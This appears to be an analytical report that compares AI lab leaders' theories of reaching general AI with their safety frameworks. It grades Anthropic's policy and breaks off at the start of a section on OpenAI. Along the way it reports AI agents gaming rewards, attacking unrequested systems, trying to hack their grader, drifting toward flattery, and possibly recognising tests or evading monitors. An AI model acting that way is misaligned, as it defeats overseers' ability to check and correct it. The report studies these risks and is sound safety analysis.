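# How AI lab leaders' theories of the path to general AI shape their safety priorities

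## What the roadmaps are and how to test their effect on safety work

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do most or all of the mental work humans can do. Several companies are trying to build it, and their leaders disagree about how. Some expect to get there with larger versions of today's language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Others think language models lack something that making them larger won't supply. A roadmap is a leader's public account of which technical steps lead to general AI, and roughly when.

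The same companies publish policies on the dangers of their technology, do research on those dangers and hire people to reduce them. One would expect this safety work to reflect their leaders' roadmaps. For example, a leader who thinks general AI needs a body has much more reason to worry about robots hurting people than one who thinks it needs only a bigger language model. Testing whether safety work follows roadmaps in this way requires listing what each roadmap predicts before looking at what the labs do.

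AI lab leaders disagree widely about how close general AI is. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) compares the views of several who spoke at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, expected "Nobel-level" scientific research from AI within two years. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put the chance of general AI within the decade at 50% and thought it might take one or two more breakthroughs. Yann LeCun, who had recently left Meta to found AMI Labs, said that language models will never reach general AI. Part of the disagreement is about what "general AI" means. Hassabis counts a system as general only if it has every cognitive ability humans have, up to the creativity of great scientists and artists. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, has said that we are already beginning to slip past general AI,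 which suggests a lower bar.

### How a language model is made

Most of the theories locate the problem in a particular part of the present method, which has three main steps.

In pretraining, developers train a neural network to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, and often pictures and sound. The network consists of simple connected units, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. When a prediction is poor, the training procedure adjusts the weights. Developers track progress by the loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

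Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model learns by trial and error and is rewarded for successful behaviour. At first, most of the reward came from people rating the model's answers. Developers now also set tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the magazine Transformer, credits this training with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use.

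The company then releases the model, and its weights stop changing. Users can put new information into a conversation, and the company can train an updated version, but the model does not learn from its work as a new employee would. This limits the model but is convenient for safety, because customers use the same weights that the company tested.

### Four ideas about the way forward

Scaling means improving AI by training similar systems with more computing power and data. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion adjustable numbers, compared with 1.5 billion in the earlier GPT-2, and it learned from far more text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, states the theory behind scaling in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He writes that the many methods of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from the single, simple process of training a predictor on a very large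 body of data.

Recent figures support this view. The loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, according to Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). It is less clear how much of such progress comes from sheer size. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, has said that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train and that people tend to overestimate the figure, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press report on Anthropic's loss curves.

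Many who believe in scaling also believe in recursive self-improvement, in which a model good enough at programming and research could develop better AI, which would then continue the research. This gives them an answer to almost any objection, because if language models lack some ability, a scaled-up one might discover how to add it. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, described this possibility to Transformer but doubted that it would happen soon, since a language model might struggle to think outside the methods that produced it.

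A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. A person can predict what will happen if they pull the bottom tin out of a stack, and a machine with a good world model could predict it too. According to Kahn, LeCun argues that a system can't act sensibly unless it can predict the consequences of its actions, because planning depends on such predictions. A robot running V-JEPA 2, a Meta model built on LeCun's ideas, moved particular objects on command without having seen them before.

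The crux is whether language models already contain some kind of world model, and Transformer describes evidence on both sides. In 2022 researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a view of the board, and found a representation of the board in its internal activity. Other researchers later trained models to give nearly flawless driving directions in New York, and found an internal map full of nonsensical routes. So a model can predict something very well and still represent it poorly.

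Continual learning is learning that continues after release, so the system in use keeps changing. An office assistant with this ability would learn a firm's habits in its first months and still know them a year later. Current models mostly lack this ability because training a network on a new task often makes it worse at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting (Arthur Goemans, Dan Altman and colleagues, *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, 2026).

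In *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, an interview transcribed by The Transcript Desk, Pachocki agreed that continual learning is the goal but was "a little confused" by the new companies devoted to it. He thinks language models already learn from the contents of a conversation, without changes to their weights, and that scaling makes them better at it. Where the learning is stored matters for safety because people can read and delete stored text, while a change spread across billions of weights is very hard to inspect.

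Embodiment is the view that general AI needs to perceive and act in the physical world, for example through robots. On this view, a machine learns what a plate is much better by stacking plates than by reading about them. The driving test is a common example. The Transformer article reports that its writer passed after about 50 hours of supervised driving, while a language model trained on every book about driving cannot drive. But Waymo's self-driving system has a body and has still needed more than 200 million miles on real roads. Physical experience may be necessary for general AI, but it has not yet made machines learn quickly.

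World models and embodiment are distinct, though easily confused. A system can learn a world model from video without moving anything, and a robot can run on an adapted language model with no separate world model.

Few leaders hold just one of the four ideas. Pachocki treats continual learning as the goal and scaling as the way to reach it. Hassabis leads a company that scales language models, but he gives roughly even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing, and his candidates include continual learning, long-term memory and better planning. LeCun wants world models and also says "We need the real world". David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind and left to found Ineffable Intelligence, is betting on systems that learn from their own experience without imitating human data. This is close to continual learning but differs because a company could stop the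 trial and error at release. It makes more sense to ask which ideas a leader holds, and how strongly, than to sort leaders into four camps.

### What each idea should lead a lab to fear

If general AI comes from scaling up pretrained models, the obvious danger is misuse, meaning harm done by people who use an AI system for bad ends. A model that learns chemistry, biology and programming from a large part of the internet also learns things that help people make weapons or break into computers. The trained model is also a file of weights, so a thief who copies it gets all its capabilities and can remove the safeguards. And since these models are good at programming, they may come to automate AI research, which could speed up development beyond what people can oversee.

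With world models, the danger comes from planning. The system simulates many courses of action and picks the one with the highest score. A plan's score can be written as S = V + E, where V is the value people actually place on the outcome and E is the error in how they wrote the objective down. Picking the highest S favours plans with a high E as well as a high V, and the more plans the system can search, the larger the errors it is likely to find. In an early OpenAI experiment that Transformer recounts, agents in a boat-racing game steered in circles to collect points and ignored the finish line. Those agents found their trick by trial and error, where their developers could watch. A system with an accurate world model could find such a trick while planning and use it on the first real attempt.

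Marblestone argues that language models have less of this problem because they learn roughly normal human values from their training text. If so, a lab that moves away from human text loses a protection that a scaling lab gets with almost no extra work, and so has more reason to work on objectives.

Continual learning gives up the convenience of fixed weights, because each update voids earlier checks on the model. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) calls this "loss of certification". Between release and retirement, a model gathers test reports, integration checks, outside approvals and a red-team review, in which testers try to make it misbehave. All of these apply only to one exact set of weights. Goemans and colleagues say a safe model could also drift if malicious users fed it harmful data or if it accidentally lost its safety training. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) warns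 that planted data could steer a model that learns quickly toward false or harmful beliefs.

There is some experimental evidence for drift. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) collects studies in which further training weakened a model's safety behaviour. It also cites work in which stored experience changed what an agent refused to do, or made it more likely to flatter its user, so keeping the weights fixed does not fully prevent drift. These results come from particular test settings, so we cannot infer from them how often a commercial system would drift.

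*Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that a fixed system is not a safe alternative because its behaviour gets worse as the world changes. That may well be right, but a lab that updates its systems for this reason still has to decide when an update calls for new tests, so the prediction for continual learning holds.

Embodiment makes errors harder to catch before they cause harm. A person can check a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but a robot may have already moved by the time anyone notices its error. Goemans and colleagues make the same point about two familiar faults of language models, false statements and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules). In a robot, either can become a physical danger. An attacker who takes control of a fleet of robots can act physically, which fooling a chatbot does not allow.

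| Idea | Where the present method falls short | Risks the idea should lead a lab to fear | What preparation would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Nowhere in kind; each step needs more computing power and data | Misuse of a capable general model; stolen weights; automated AI research | Tests for help with weapons and hacking; strong security for weights; a threshold for AI that does AI research |
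| World models | Pretraining, because predicting text does not teach cause and effect | Planning toward a badly specified objective | Tests for plans that meet the stated goal and defeat its purpose; limits on what a planner may do |
| Continual learning | Release with fixed weights | Change after testing, through planted data or lost safety training | Repeated tests after release; rules on which updates need fresh approval; a way to restore an earlier version |
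| Embodiment | Pretraining and reinforcement learning, because both happen without a body | Physical harm; hijacked machines | Limits on force and speed; emergency stops; tests of attacks on a robot's instructions |

A leader who holds two of these ideas should prepare for the risks in both rows. A prediction fails if a lab neglects a risk that its roadmap makes pressing, or works hard on one that its roadmap gives it little reason to fear. General concern about misalignment, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its developers did not intend, does little to distinguish the theories because it is compatible with all of them. The kind of misalignment a lab works on distinguishes them better. Work on flawed objectives in planners fits world models, and work on values that shift after release fits continual learning.

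### What a safety framework contains

A lab's safety framework is the main evidence of what it prepares for. This is a published policy on which severe risks the company tracks and what it does when a model comes close to posing them. The first appeared in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the twelve that then existed. METR found nine recurring elements, including security for model weights, safeguards on release, conditions for halting release or development, and rules on when to test.

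The central element is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. It works as an if-then commitment. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the company tightens security, restricts access and monitors use. Nine of the twelve frameworks had such thresholds, and eleven covered the security of model weights.

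Companies revise these documents often. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's framework, from 3.0 in February 2026 to 3.4, so anyone describing what a framework contains has to name the version.

METR also lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research as the dangers that frameworks most commonly cover. Together with the security of weights, these make up nearly all of the scaling row of the table. So when a scaling lab's framework covers those risks, that is weak evidence that its roadmap shaped the framework, because any company that copied the usual format would cover them too. The other three rows are more informative, because none of the twelve companies in METR's comparison includes robots or continued learning among its covered risks. A lab that adds one of them has departed from common practice, and its roadmap might be the reason.

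### The three-step scale

Each risk in the table gets one of three grades for each lab:

- Prepared for: the lab has a threshold or test for the risk and has assigned a safeguard to it.
- Named only: the lab mentions the risk but has neither.
- Absent: the risk does not appear.

Some labs will have only one half, such as a test without a corresponding safeguard. These labs get the lower grade, with a note of which half exists. If a lab has no framework, its grade is based on its other publications and is less certain.

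Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used a finer scale in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scoring twelve frameworks on 65 criteria from 0% to 100%, with totals from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. They concede that the line between a "partially addressed" criterion (25%) and a "moderately addressed" one (50%) is not always sharp. A three-step scale loses detail, but two readers are more likely to agree on a score, and judging whether a lab prepares for a risk at all does not require percentages. Neither scale measures quality, so a company could set a threshold far too high and still count as prepared.

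### What the evidence can and cannot show

A framework states a company's intentions. Stelling and colleagues point out that the company may do more in private than it writes down, or may break its commitments. As an example of a broken commitment, they cite xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without the customary report on test results, even though it had committed in its framework to share them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that there are no standard outside audits to tell these cases apart.

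Omissions are even harder to interpret, because most of the twelve companies do not explain why they leave a risk out. Cohere, a rare exception, rejects the risk of self-replicating AI on the grounds that research on the subject is immature. For most of the others, "absent" could mean that the leadership considered a risk and dismissed it, or that nobody raised it.

Published research shows what a lab can do and is willing to reveal. It omits secret work, which probably skews the record, because labs have the most reason to hide what is commercially valuable. When Pachocki released OpenAI's loss figures, he noted that they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's figures, released two weeks later, included three internal models that the company had not made public, the oldest from August 2026. Outsiders therefore did not see the August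 model's figures until December. Labs may hide less of their safety research, since publishing it improves their reputation. If so, a count of papers would overstate safety's share of the work.

Job advertisements are harder to make misleading, because a company that wants robot engineers has to ask for them. They can also reveal plans that leaders have not announced. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) inferred from nine openings at Google DeepMind that the company was building a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. But they warn that one posting may lead to ten hires, one or none, and that twenty openings could belong to a large team or to one that does not exist yet. A lab whose safety group is fully staffed might advertise no safety jobs.

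The three sources can each be wrong in different ways, so agreement among them is better evidence than a strong result from one. If a company's framework sets a threshold for a risk, its researchers publish on that risk, and it is hiring people to work on it, the preparation is very likely real.

### Limits of the test

There are few labs, only a dozen or so frameworks, and only a few leaders behind each idea, so one company can create or erase an apparent pattern, and no statistical method will fix that. The cases can show that a roadmap and a set of safety priorities are consistent, and sometimes that a leader explicitly connected them, but they are too few to reliably estimate the size of the effect.

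Leaders also speak partly to persuade investors. AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence and World Labs, another world-model company, each raised about a billion dollars or more in 2026, and a distinctive theory of intelligence helps a newcomer explain why it deserves the money. Transformer reports that Alexandre LeBrun, who runs AMI Labs, predicted that within six months "every company will call itself a world model to raise funding". If a leader's roadmap is mainly a sales pitch, there is no reason to expect the lab's safety work to follow it.

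Finally, a company's roadmap and safety priorities may match because its business shaped both. A company that earns its money from a language model has a strong interest in believing that language models lead to general AI. Customers can misuse the model and rivals can steal it, so the company would prepare for both even if its leaders had no theory of how to reach general AI.

Timing and personal consequences help somewhat with this. LeCun argued against relying on language models while he still worked at Meta, and according to Kahn, he told an audience at Davos that the view had made him unpopular at the company. Silver worked on reinforcement learning for more than a decade before founding a company on it. In both cases the theory came before the business. The order is rarely as clear for leaders who already sell language models, so the most useful evidence about them is a safety measure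 that is needed under their roadmap but not for their current product.

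## Anthropic: scaling until AI can do AI research

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects further scaling to produce models that can do much of the remaining AI research themselves, a form of recursive self-improvement.

Anthropic should therefore prepare for the risks of scaling, above all AI research that runs faster than people can supervise it. It has much less reason to prepare for hijacked robots or for models that change after release.

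### From a smooth trend to a feedback loop

In *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), Anthropic argued that models improve predictably with more data and computing power, and that AI could have an effect comparable to the industrial revolution, perhaps within a decade. In his 2026 essays, Amodei makes the same argument but expects that effect sooner.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) bases his forecast on how quickly AI has improved. Three years before the essay, models struggled with primary-school arithmetic and could barely write a line of code. By January 2026, engineers were handing over almost all their coding to them. Amodei concedes that the trend might stop but notes that it has held for a decade. If it continues, he thinks AI will surpass people at almost every task within a few years.

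This is an extrapolation that doesn't depend on any account of how the models work. It fails if scaling doesn't produce some essential ability, as believers in world models or embodiment expect.

AI already writes much of Anthropic's code, which helps the company build its next models faster. Amodei therefore thinks that extrapolating the current trend probably underestimates the speed of progress. In January he thought models might be only one or two years from building the next generation on their own. He wrote that what he calls "powerful AI" could also be one or two years away, or considerably further. He compares powerful AI to a country of 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. This is a more demanding standard than doing most of the mental work humans can do.

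By autumn, Amodei was describing the loop as already under way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had estimated in May that there was a more than 60% chance that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

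Amodei also has a theory of risk, which shapes the kind of safety work Anthropic does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he founded the company on the belief that the danger depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. A careful company could then make its own models safer and, by example, push its competitors to do the same. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment and thinks Anthropic's strategy makes no sense without it. If making powerful AI safe requires a scientific breakthrough that nobody has made yet, then good tests, good security and moderate caution won't be enough, and a careful company at the frontier mostly speeds up the race.

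### What Anthropic's own figures show

Marina Favaro and Clark published internal evidence for the loop in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* in June 2026. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code and not their quality. When Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March, the median respondent said AI let them produce about four times as much, but Favaro and Clark suspect the true gain was somewhat lower.

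They also report a test that Anthropic repeats with every model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speedup. The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, so these results don't imply that real training runs will become 52 times faster. But every model faced the same task, and the improvement over eleven months is very large.

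In another experiment, agents running on Claude worked on an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Favaro and Clark measure success on a scale where 0% is the weak supervisor's own performance and 100% is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

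Those choices are crucial because a model that can carry out any experiment but can't tell which ones are worth doing is a very good assistant, and people still set the pace. To measure judgement, Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 was judged better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64%.

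A footnote reports that Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher's next move had been strong, and there the models won only about 20% of the time. The models often found a better route when a person had gone wrong, but they seldom improved on a good decision, so the earlier result does not show near-superhuman judgement. A lab can save a lot of time this way, but it still needs somebody who makes good decisions.

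Favaro and Clark reply that most progress in AI is incremental and needs little inspiration, so research would speed up a great deal even if Claude never acquired good judgement. They also note that Amdahl's law limits this speedup, because the part of a process that stays slow caps the speed of the whole. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the overall speedup is 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s). With 90% of the work ten times faster, research goes about 5.3 times faster. Even if that 90% took no time, research would go only 10 times faster. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because its staff now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

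In June, Favaro and Clark thought the evidence pointed to this partly automated future, in which humans still choose the direction. They considered a stall unlikely. In full recursive self-improvement, humans would no longer do any of the work, and the pace would depend on computing power.

### Why there would be little warning

The extrapolation implies short timelines, and the feedback loop implies little warning, since each generation of models shortens the wait for the next. Suppose a lab sees the first signs of a dangerous ability and estimates, from the time its last few models took, that it has a year to build safeguards. If AI is speeding up the research, the lab will have less than a year, and its error will be largest when the danger is greatest.

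Safety tests don't speed up as easily. In its announcement of version 3.0 of its safety framework, Anthropic (2026) describes the trouble it had assessing the risk from biological weapons. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish.

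Legislation is slower still. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree.

In an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader evaluating their work. The damage was minimal, but in his September essay Amodei worries that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, so on that estimate it would publish one to four more before then.

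### The four thresholds

Anthropic first published its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023, and other companies then imitated it. Version 3.4, the latest that METR lists, took effect on July 8, 2026 and sets four capability thresholds. For each threshold, the policy lists safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever others do, and more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry because it says it cannot promise them alone.

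Two of the thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers weapons that already exist. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's safeguards here include classifiers, separate models that screen conversations for dangerous content. The company also restricts access, pays outsiders who find ways around its defences and protects the model's weights against theft.

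The higher threshold is for novel weapons. A model crosses it if a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one of the few hundred leading specialists could use the model instead. In version 3.0, the weapon had to be capable of far more damage than COVID-19, but by version 3.4 comparable damage was enough. Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to advise governments on detecting such weapons early.

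Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets, some ability to act on their own and some capacity for deception. The company fears irreversible sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. It expects the danger to appear first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. This worry is more closely tied to Anthropic's roadmap than a general concern about misalignment would be, because it makes the most sense for a company that plans to hand its research to its models.

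The last threshold is for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic will also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress accelerates dramatically and automation is a likely cause.

Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that version 3.0 dropped cyberattacks, along with nuclear and radiological weapons, from the risks that the company checks for under the policy. This counts against the prediction, because scaling produces models that are good at programming and Amodei lists cyberattacks among the main dangers of AI. According to Favaro and Clark, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of an Anthropic security project. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic dropped cyberattacks because its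 models would pass every test. No level of hacking ability triggers stronger safeguards under the policy, though the company says that its usage rules and other work deal with dangers the policy doesn't cover.

### How a ninefold gain becomes 81-fold

Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as double the normal rate of progress and explains in a footnote what doubling means. If developers in a normal year use 3 times as much computing power and find methods that get 3 times as much out of it, the combined effect is that of 3 × 3 = 9 times as much computing power. At double the rate, two years of such progress happen in one, so the yearly gain is 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

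Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain in effective computing power, because gains of this kind multiply. A 9-fold yearly gain therefore becomes 81-fold, not 18-fold, and the time it takes effective computing power to double falls from about 3.8 months to about 1.9.

Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to cross Anthropic's threshold, because progress would not necessarily double too. Researchers with twice as many ideas may still have to wait for the same chips. Anthropic's staff could therefore report that AI had quadrupled their output without implying that the company had crossed the threshold.

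Anthropic measures the acceleration against two baselines: the rate of progress it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Progress has to be twice as fast as both to cross the threshold. In July 2026 the company decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI only kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed sharply, because a steady trend may stay steady. The threshold is meant to identify the start of a runaway process, and Anthropic admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

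This threshold certainly comes late. Until February 2026, Anthropic also had a lower one, for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. In the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) judged on February 10 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped it. Even without that threshold, the new policy requires the written case about misalignment that the threshold had called for. But Mowshowitz wanted a threshold between the abilities of Opus 4.6 and the runaway process, and Anthropic itself writes that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds may be sensible.

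In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Mowshowitz's more serious objection is to the safeguards. At this threshold Anthropic plans ambitious security research, complete records of its AI development that other AI systems check for problems, systematic checks of Claude's behaviour, better internal attacks on its own defences, and published reports with outside review. Mowshowitz thinks all of these are worth having but that none addresses the central danger of a very rapid gain in capability. That seems right, because better records might reveal that research had become too fast to supervise but would not slow it down.

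Amodei now supports slowing AI development, though he still opposes stopping it. He used to think a pause made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of powerful ones. He compares studying them for this purpose to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. In November he called for legislation with a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Under it, a company might wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. The proposal follows closely from his roadmap, because a delay between generations is useful only if each generation helps build the next.

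### Why the company tests only AI research

The automated-research threshold covers more than AI. Anthropic writes that rapid automated progress in energy, robotics or weapons development could also threaten international security or upset the balance of power. For now, it tests only for the automation of AI research. Its reasons are that AI research probably suits the strengths of current systems, that it is easier to assess than the other fields, and that it could by itself speed up AI so much that all the other threats develop very quickly.

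Only the last reason depends on the roadmap. The other two are practical, and any AI company could give them, since it employs AI researchers whose work it can compare with a model's and probably employs no energy researchers. The last reason would justify starting with AI research even if robotics were just as easy to test. It is also the oldest of the three. When Anthropic first added an AI research threshold, in October 2024, it wrote that the ability to do AI research could bring rapid and unpredictable advances and might give early warning of automation in other fields. Favaro and Clark also expect AI research to come first, and write that robotics "might quickly follow" once AI can improve itself.

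If they are right about "quickly", however, the theory is also a reason to write the other tests now. If a model triggered the AI research test, Anthropic would have very little time to work out how to measure automated robotics or weapons research. A model could also be excellent at designing motors or explosives but mediocre at AI research, and Anthropic would have no test to detect this.

The date of that first threshold also helps separate the roadmap's influence from that of the business. In October 2024 Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code, and the company had not yet released its coding agent. No customer could have automated AI research with Claude at that time. Anthropic prepared for automated AI research anyway, which is hard to explain unless its leaders expected it.

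The grades below are for version 3.4 of the policy, supplemented by the leaders' essays.

| Risk | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological misuse | Prepared for | Two thresholds, with classifiers and restricted access |
| Hacking by users | Named only | Amodei names it, but the policy has no threshold; safeguards exist outside the policy at most |
| Stolen weights | Prepared for | Security measures attached to the weapons and research thresholds |
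| Automated AI research | Prepared for | A threshold with safeguards, though none that slows the research |
| Automated research in energy, robotics and weapons | Named only | Safeguards but no test |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Prepared for | A threshold, monitoring and regular risk reports |
| Planning toward a badly specified objective | Named only | Amodei describes agents that attacked their grader, but the policy has no separate threshold |
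| Change after release | Absent | The thresholds do not cover models that keep learning in use |
| Physical harm and hijacked robots | Absent | Robotics appears only as a field of research |

The grade for hacking is the least certain, because Anthropic may have tests and safeguards that its policy doesn't mention. Otherwise, the pattern is close to what the roadmap predicts. Copying is a weaker explanation for this pattern at Anthropic than at other companies, because Anthropic's framework came first.

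### METR's doubts about the misalignment case

Anthropic writes down its case for safety and lets others review it, so there is some outside evidence of how well it has prepared for misalignment.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the risk that misaligned models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's August 2026 report raised the rating from very low to low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. Others are that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely and that Anthropic's monitoring and restrictions would probably prevent a catastrophe if some misalignment existed.

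A model might be safe because it can't carry out serious sabotage, because it wouldn't try to, or because someone would catch it. Writing for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the report, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

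Limited ability is the easiest of these to show, because testers can ask a model to slip a flaw past a monitor and see whether it succeeds. Good intentions are much harder to establish, because a model with bad aims would behave well whenever it recognised a test. The evidence on ability also has limits. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that they may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and that their abilities may change suddenly with scale.

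Anthropic's policy allows for a case of this kind, which may at first rely heavily on the limits of what models can do but will need more evidence about their behaviour and better controls as the risk becomes harder to rule out. Amodei expects AI to outdo humans at essentially everything within a few years, presumably including deceiving a monitor. If his roadmap is correct, the models' limits, which are the strongest part of Anthropic's safety case, will be the first part to stop holding, and Anthropic will have to rely instead on the behavioural evidence and controls that METR found weak.

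Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication or redact anything. It redacted nothing, and its feedback led to minor changes that did not alter the conclusions. Later, in September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they can examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. METR's November review of automated research already drew on extensive non-public data. Evaluators with that kind of access could test the monitoring themselves instead of judging it from the company's description, as Jurkovic and colleagues had to.

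## OpenAI: building an automated AI researcher

OpenAI's leaders also expect AI to take over AI research. They have set dates of September 2026 for an automated "research intern" and March 2028 for an automated researcher. They see this researcher as the next stage of scaling and as a way to make AI safe.

A lab with this plan should prepare for research that speeds up beyond its control. It should also closely monitor the AI that does the research because, if misaligned, it could tamper with its successors. Like any scaling lab, it should also prepare for misuse and theft.

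### From scaling to automated research

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) traces OpenAI's theory back to about 2017, when several of the lab's projects were improving steadily with more computing power. These included systems that learned games by playing against themselves, robots, and networks that modelled text, which were a precursor of the GPT models. OpenAI therefore sought far more computing power than it had planned for and concentrated on a few methods that could use it. Pachocki sees later algorithms largely as discoveries made in the course of scaling, since progress on algorithms tends to go with access to computing power.

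OpenAI next developed reasoning models. In mid-2023, a project called RLSlow gave the company confidence that it could use reinforcement learning to teach pretrained models to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Such a model can use more computing power on a harder problem by writing for longer. Pachocki and a colleague spent the night of the RLSlow result at the office, trying to take in that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves.

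Pachocki calls automated AI research "a more dramatic form of scaling intelligence with compute". Until now, a lab with more chips has needed people to come up with ideas and test them, but an automated researcher would let it use chips for that work too. Based on internal results, he strongly expects that the current pace of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He adds that greatly accelerating the research in the short term may not be the right choice for the field.

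The theory already affects what OpenAI works on. Pachocki believes the company could make its models better at mathematics research by focusing on it, but automated AI research and alignment seem more urgent to him. He and Altman have set out three "north stars" for OpenAI: the automated researcher, the benefits of scientific progress and economic growth, and a personal AGI for everyone. He considers the first by far the most urgent. He also thinks AI can become very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability, as long as it surpasses people in enough of them. This threshold is much lower than Hassabis's, and it gives OpenAI a reason to prepare for severe risks before anyone agrees that general AI has arrived.

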